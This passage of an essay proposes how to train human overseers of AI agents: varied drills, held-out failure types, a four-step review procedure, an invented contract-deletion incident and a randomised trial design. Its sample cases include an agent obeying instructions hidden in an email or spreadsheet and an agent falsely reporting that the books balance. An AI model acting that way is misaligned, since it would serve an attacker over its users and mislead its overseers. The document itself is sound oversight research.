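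An organisation with a list of 12 failure types could teach eight each term and hold out four for testing. After each test, it would add those four to the syllabus and hold out new ones. Incidents elsewhere are a good source of new types, since others may already know about a failure that is new to the overseers, as at Three Mile Island. The list also needs revising whenever the AI system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete, as the EDPS points out in its checklist.

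The course should include alarming events that are harmless, like the target drones that Fogarty wanted to fly as simulated airliners, and failures that look ordinary, like the silent defects that people usually missed in the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

### Working through a suspicious case

Trainees would practise the same four steps on every suspicious case:

1. **Limit the harm if the cause is unclear.** Check whether the agent could still destroy something, send something out or spend money, and take away its power to do so. Symptom-based procedures for reactors follow the same principle.
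2. **Record the evidence before reading anyone's interpretation of it.** Read the agent's task and log, and write down what happened in order. Only then open the alert's label or the scenario brief. This adapts sequential unmasking from forensic laboratories.
3. **Name a rival explanation, and an observation that would refute the current one.** Then look for that observation. The Navy's critical-thinking training helped officers notice conflicting evidence.
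4. **Give the log to a second reader who has not seen the brief.** In Dror and Hampikian's study, most DNA analysts who did not know the details of the case disagreed with those who did.

The second step requires a software change. Alerts usually arrive labelled with the suspected cause, so the console would have to direct the overseer to an agent before showing the label. Some trainees would probably still guess the cause from the type of alarm.

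The third step could easily become a formality, because trainees may believe they are looking for alternatives when they are not, as the chess players did. A trainee should therefore have to make a specific prediction, such as "if this is theft, the agent will have tried to contact an outside address". Mitchell and colleagues propose software that displays similar prompts, including "what evidence would change your mind?", at high-stakes moments.

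A second reader can weaken oversight if each person relies on the other. Gaube and colleagues applied their planning template to an AI hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that it would become unclear which overseer was responsible for what. One person should therefore have the final decision, and the second reader should write down a conclusion before the two talk. The EDPS describes a similar arrangement, in which two people assess a case at the same time without knowing each other's view.

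In the debriefing, the trainer would replay the log and ask which entries each explanation could account for. A record of the files each trainee opened would show whether they had looked for contrary evidence. Trainees who guessed the right cause for a bad reason would lose marks, and those who reached a wrong but well-supported conclusion would gain some. All trainees would still need to learn the true cause, because without such feedback people may not adjust how much they rely on a system.

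Training would continue after the course. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's live output. An overseer who missed one could be given a break, a different task or more training. They also want overseers to do the underlying work regularly without AI, to keep up their skill. They warn that planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse in performance reviews.

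### A sample session of 20 cases

A session late in the course might contain this mixture, in random order:

| Kind of case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 8 | An agent corrects the accounts it was given |
| Harmless but alarming | 4 | An agent sends files to an unfamiliar address, which turns out to be the approved backup service |
| Rehearsed failure, usual form | 2 | An agent obeys instructions hidden in an email |
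| Rehearsed failure, new form | 2 | The instructions are in a spreadsheet and take effect an hour later |
| Failure that looks ordinary | 2 | An agent reports that the books balance, having left out the refunds |
| Failure from outside the syllabus | 1 | Two agents keep overwriting each other's corrections |
| Unresolved | 1 | The log ends before the cause is clear |

Seven of the 20 cases are failures and 12 are harmless. A trainee who reported every case would catch all seven failures but raise 12 false alarms, so trainers should score both failures caught and false alarms. They should also vary the mixture between sessions, or trainees will start counting how many failures are left. At ten minutes a case, the session takes more than three hours and would probably work better over two mornings.

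The unresolved case lets trainees practise reporting uncertainty. The one failure from outside the syllabus shows them that the syllabus is incomplete, but it should not be one of the held-out failures used to evaluate the course.

A failure rate of 35% is far higher than any overseer should see in live work. Tai's experiment with virtual fires suggests that telling trainees this would probably not be enough. The course should therefore end with a long run of ordinary logs, perhaps 100 with one failure or none, though even that would not reproduce a live failure rate of one in 1,000.

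### An incident that resembles a data leak

The two kinds of training might lead to different responses to the following invented incident. An AI agent files contracts for an engineering firm. It compresses every contract more than seven years old, replaces its name with a number and moves it to an archive. At the start of each hour, the archive permanently deletes anything more than ten years old.

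At 13:55 a software update changes how the firm's computers store dates. The agent can't read the new format, so it treats every contract as dating from 1 January 1970, a common default for a missing date. At 14:02 it starts compressing, renaming and moving current contracts. At 14:06 a monitoring tool raises an alert for possible data theft.

Both overseers have rehearsed a data leak in which an agent compressed files, disguised their names and uploaded them to an outside address. In the scripted course, the correct response was always to block outside connections but leave the agent running, so that security staff could trace where it was trying to send the files.

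| Time | Script-trained overseer | Variably trained overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:06 | Reads the alert, then finds compressed and renamed files in the log | Pauses the agent and copies every folder it has changed, including the archive |
| 14:10 | Blocks outside connections and leaves the agent running | Writes down the order of events, then reads the alert |
| 14:20 | Finds no uploads and concludes that the block worked | Lists theft and a filing fault as possible causes, and checks for attempts to connect |
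| 14:35 | Waits for security staff to trace the thief | Asks a second reader, who wonders why a contract signed last month has the date 1970 |
| 15:00 | Sees the archive delete the contracts and concludes that the thief is destroying evidence | Restores the deleted contracts from the copy |

The script-trained overseer carries out the response to a leak without a mistake. But the overseer takes the lack of uploads as confirmation that the block worked, when it should have raised doubts about theft, and then treats the deletion as further evidence of a thief. This is scenario fixation. Checking the network record could have prevented it, because a thief shut out by the block would have left failed attempts to connect, and the agent made none. The agent also took the contracts in alphabetical order, including worthless ones, as a filing program would.

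The overseer with varied training saves the contracts before knowing why they are in danger. This matters because there is only weak evidence that varied practice helps people diagnose unfamiliar failures. Even if the second reader had missed the date, the firm would still have had its copy. Pausing would also have stopped a real leak, though security staff might then have found it harder to trace its destination.

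### A trial of scripted and varied training

A randomised trial could test whether varied training has this advantage. Researchers would randomly assign people to scripted training, varied training or no training on failures. Everyone would first learn to use the console, so that the untrained group could read the logs. The two trained groups would then spend equal time on the same types of failure with the same instructors, while the untrained group did unrelated work.

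In the test, everyone should work alone and follow the same written procedure. If only the varied group had second readers and a checklist, the trial would have the same weakness as the final TADMUS experiment, which could not show which part of its package had worked. Separate trials could test second readers and recording evidence first.

A week later, each person would review 20 new cases: one held-out failure, two rehearsed failures and 17 harmless sessions, several of which would look alarming. The researchers should use six types of failure and, within every group, hold out a different type for each sixth of the participants. Each type would then be new to some people and familiar to others, so the result would not depend on one unusually hard or easy case.

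| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Detection of the held-out failure | The person stops or reports the agent and points to a relevant log entry |
| Correct description | Markers who do not know the person's group compare the description with the true cause |
| False alarms | The share of harmless sessions that the person reports |
| Time | Minutes from the first visible sign to the report |

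Markers should score detection and description separately, because the script-trained overseer in the contract incident would pass on detection and fail on description. They should also count how often people give the held-out failure the name of a rehearsed one, which is the most direct measure of the error that drills may cause. Asking people afterwards what certain log entries contained, as Manzey and colleagues did, would help show whether people misread the evidence or read it correctly but gave it too little weight.

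#### How many people it needs

Suppose scripted training leads 40% of people to detect the held-out failure and varied training leads 60% to do so. The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and p̄ is their average. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With p₁ = 0.4, p₂ = 0.6 and p̄ = 0.5:

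n = (1.386 + 0.582)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 97

Three groups of 97 make 291 people, before allowing for dropouts. That is far more than took part in the Berlin or Delft experiments, but fewer than the 418 in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues.

Testing each person on three held-out failures would reduce the required sample to about 52 people per group if each person's three results were moderately correlated (0.3). But someone who has just met one unfamiliar failure may start looking for another, so researchers should also report results from the first failure separately.

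#### Why it needs an untrained group

A comparison of the two courses alone cannot show whether scripted drills do harm. In each of these invented results, varied training beats scripted training by 20 percentage points:

| Untrained | Scripted | Varied | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 60% | Both courses helped, and varied training helped more |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | Scripted training had no effect |
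| 60% | 40% | 60% | Scripted training did harm, and varied training had no effect |

Without the first column, all three results would look the same, although they should lead to different decisions. A company that could not afford varied training should keep its scripted drills in the first case and stop using them to teach diagnosis in the third.

If the scripted group reported fewer held-out failures than the untrained group, the two groups' false alarm rates would help to explain why. If the scripted group also raised fewer false alarms, its members might have become more reluctant to report anything. If it raised as many, the drills had probably made its members worse at recognising unfamiliar failures.

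Harm from scripted training may be harder to find than benefit because it could be smaller. With 97 people per group and 40% detection among the untrained, the trial would have an 80% chance of finding harm only if the training cut detection to about 21%. Finding a fall to 30% would take about 356 people per group. Even if the smaller trial found no harm, the training could therefore still reduce detection substantially.

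### Objections to the programme

#### Cost and slower learning

Varied training need not take longer, as the Delft experiment showed. The extra expense comes from writing the cases, and trainers can reduce it by editing one real log in several ways, for example by moving the first wrong action to before or after a suspicious email. Second readers are a continuing cost, so most organisations would have to reserve them for decisions with serious consequences. The EDPS checklist similarly limits independent review by more than one person to decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights.

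Trainees may also be slower at first, as the Delft pilots with varied practice sometimes were. Starting with scripted drills should reduce early confusion. Managers should judge the course by a later test rather than practice scores. If an organisation needs someone to start work within days, a short scripted course with close supervision may be the only practical choice.

#### Excessive suspicion

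A course full of hidden failures could teach people to distrust everything. CNIL, the French data-protection authority, warns in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024) that people sometimes reject a system's suggestions on principle, which also makes decisions worse. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use the Navy's Aegis system as an example of harm from bias against automation.

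This is a serious risk because, when failures are rare, even a small increase in suspicion leads to many needless reviews. If training raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, overseers will carry out about 200 more needless reviews in every 10,000 live sessions. The harmless cases and the long run of ordinary logs in the training should limit the increase, but no one knows by how much. An organisation should decide before the trial how many extra false alarms it would accept for each additional failure caught.

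#### Fair assessment

Held-out failures are a poor basis for decisions about people's jobs because one person may get an easier test than another, as happens with unpredictable checks for pilots. It would be fairer to certify individuals on the scripted actions and on a pool of cases whose difficulty the organisation has measured, and to use held-out failures to grade the course. If most trainees miss the same failure, the trainers can improve the course.

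A common standard would still be useful. Kahn and colleagues found hundreds of incidents in which organisations introduced automated systems without adequate training, clear information about the systems' limits or policies for their use, and they recommend qualification standards for people who use such systems. But a standard that specified every test case would bring back the predictability that the course is meant to remove.

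#### Better displays and automatic safeguards

Some organisations may get more from spending the money on equipment than on training. A correct valve indicator made a clearer difference to crews in the Halden simulator than any training did in the evidence. Kahn and colleagues also conclude that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

Equipment should therefore come first wherever designers can state in advance what an agent must never do. In the contract incident, a rule against permanently deleting recently created files would have protected the firm better than any overseer. The EDPS goes further in its checklist, advising against deploying any system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly.

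But safeguards don't remove the need for judgement. When software blocks an action, someone must still decide whether to restart the agent, and designers can't write a rule for a failure they haven't imagined. Displays can also fail to change behaviour. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts to its driver-assistance software, but did not add any training. Four months later, American regulators opened a new investigation into the software and its update.

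Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but argue that explanations and logs help only people who still have the skill and attention to use them. Researchers could test this by giving half of each group in the trial an improved display. They would need considerably more than 291 people to find out whether training helps more with one display than with the other.
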